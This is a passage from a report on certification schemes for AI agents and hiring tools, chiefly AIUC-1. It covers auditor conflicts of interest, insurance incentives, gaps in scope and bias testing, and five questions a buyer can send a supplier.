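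The line between auditing and advice is not entirely clear in AIUC-1. Schellman, the first firm to audit for it, says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant. Yet Schellman's description of its partnership with AIUC lists "certification guidance" among its services, though this may only mean explaining the process. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written for Schellman, also describes a first gap assessment in which AIUC's own team works with the applicant. This resembles an auditor's preliminary visit if AIUC only points out what is missing, but if AIUC also suggests how to fill the gaps, it will later test the results of its own advice.

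AIUC has an insurance interest. When AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, Fortune (2025) described its goal as building insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. The investors included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models run many agents. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice technology company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain a policy backed by the certificate. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance but did not mention insurance.

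Critics see a conflict of interest in this combination. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies that issuers pay, and cites the security specialist Zack Korman, who has argued that there is a conflict at every step. AIUC's founders reply that insurance makes them stricter, because the company would lose money if certified agents caused damage. Insurance claims could also improve the tests by showing which faults are expensive in practice.

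The founders' reply holds only if AIUC insures enough of the agents it certifies and keeps enough of the risk. Suppose, leaving premiums aside, that a false pass earns AIUC £30,000 in fees and that a faulty agent causes £100,000 more in expected claims than a sound one (both figures are invented). If AIUC insured every agent it certified, it would lose £70,000 on each false pass. If it insured only one in five, the extra claims would average £20,000 per false pass, and AIUC would gain £10,000. It would break even if it insured 30% of certified agents, or 60% if another insurer carried half of the risk. AIUC has not published what share of certificate holders buy insurance or how much of the risk it keeps.

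Insurance also makes a certifier strict only about harm that leads to claims. Wrong refunds and leaked data often lead to claims, but bias in hiring seldom does.

In October 2026 the accountants' association AICPA partnered with AIUC. The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It combines AIUC-1 with the AICPA's SOC 2 audits of service companies, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Accounting firms must follow professional rules on independence, which improves on supervision by AIUC alone. But a well-known name could raise trust more than the better checking justifies. Buyers should therefore ask whether the accounting firm's opinion covers AIUC's technical tests or only the company's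 controls.

### Which gaps matter most to a buyer

The most serious gap is doubt about whether the certificate covers the product on offer. If it doesn't, the label is no evidence about that product, however good the auditor is. This is the case with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the wrong department or an AIUC-1 certificate for a different agent. It may also be the case with a Know Center seal if the product has changed a lot since the prototype.

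Whether anyone tested for the harm that worries the buyer matters almost as much. For an employer choosing Fennick's tool, that harm is bias in shortlisting. ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and Know Center's guideline set no minimum for women's shortlisting rate relative to men's. A supplier may have tested for this bias anyway, and the results would then be more useful to the employer than the certificate.

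The auditor's ties come third. They matter most where one organisation has several roles and no outside body supervises it, as with Know Center and AIUC. SGS is in a similar position with the Digital Trust Label, because its accreditations for other standards do not automatically cover the label.

Missing weights are the least important gap in the record for these labels. The Digital Trust Label needs no weights, and certification under ISO/IEC 42001 does not involve adding up scores. For AIUC-1, the missing pass marks are a bigger problem than the missing weights, because a buyer who reads that an agent survived thousands of simulated attacks does not know how many it was allowed to fail. Know Center's seal is the only one whose whole pass rule is unknown because the weights and thresholds are missing.

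### What one email can settle

The buyer should write to the supplier, which wants the sale and already holds most of the documents. One email with five requests would be enough for any of the four schemes:

1. Please send the certificate with its full scope, including the product version and the edition of the criteria. For ISO/IEC 42001, please add the statement of applicability.
2. Please send the latest test results for the use we have in mind, with the counts behind them. For a hiring tool, we need the number of men and women who applied and the number shortlisted.
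3. What has changed in the product since the auditor last examined it?
4. What else has your group bought from the auditor, the certifier or the scheme owner in the past two years, including development work, advice and insurance?
5. Has any certifier refused this product, and which findings are still open?

The first request can close the gap in scope within a day. The fourth would settle whether Know Center did paid development work for this supplier. AIUC-1 holders can easily answer the second, because they receive a full audit report with the test results as well as a badge, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Intercom's own agent business. Buyers should make sure they get the latest quarterly test results, since Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. They can use the Cloud Security Alliance's public register to check that an AIUC-1 certificate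 exists. Its entries, such as *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, describe the certificate as covering a specific AI system or product.

The supplier cannot fill every gap in the record. Only SGS can name its expert panel, and only AIUC can disclose how much insurance risk it carries. Other gaps are in the labels themselves, since Know Center gives aims rather than criteria and AIUC-1 includes no test of shortlisting rates. If bias is the buyer's main concern and the supplier has no figures, the buyer can make a test on past applications a condition of the contract.

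A supplier's refusal to answer is evidence of a problem, though weaker evidence than it feels. Suppose 80% of suppliers with nothing to hide would answer fully, but only 40% of those with a serious problem would. A refusal then triples the odds of a problem (0.6/0.2). If the buyer had put the chance at 20% before asking, it rises to 43%. Some suppliers refuse because a contract with the auditor forbids them to share the report. The buyer can then offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, and if the supplier still declines, the contract is a less convincing explanation.
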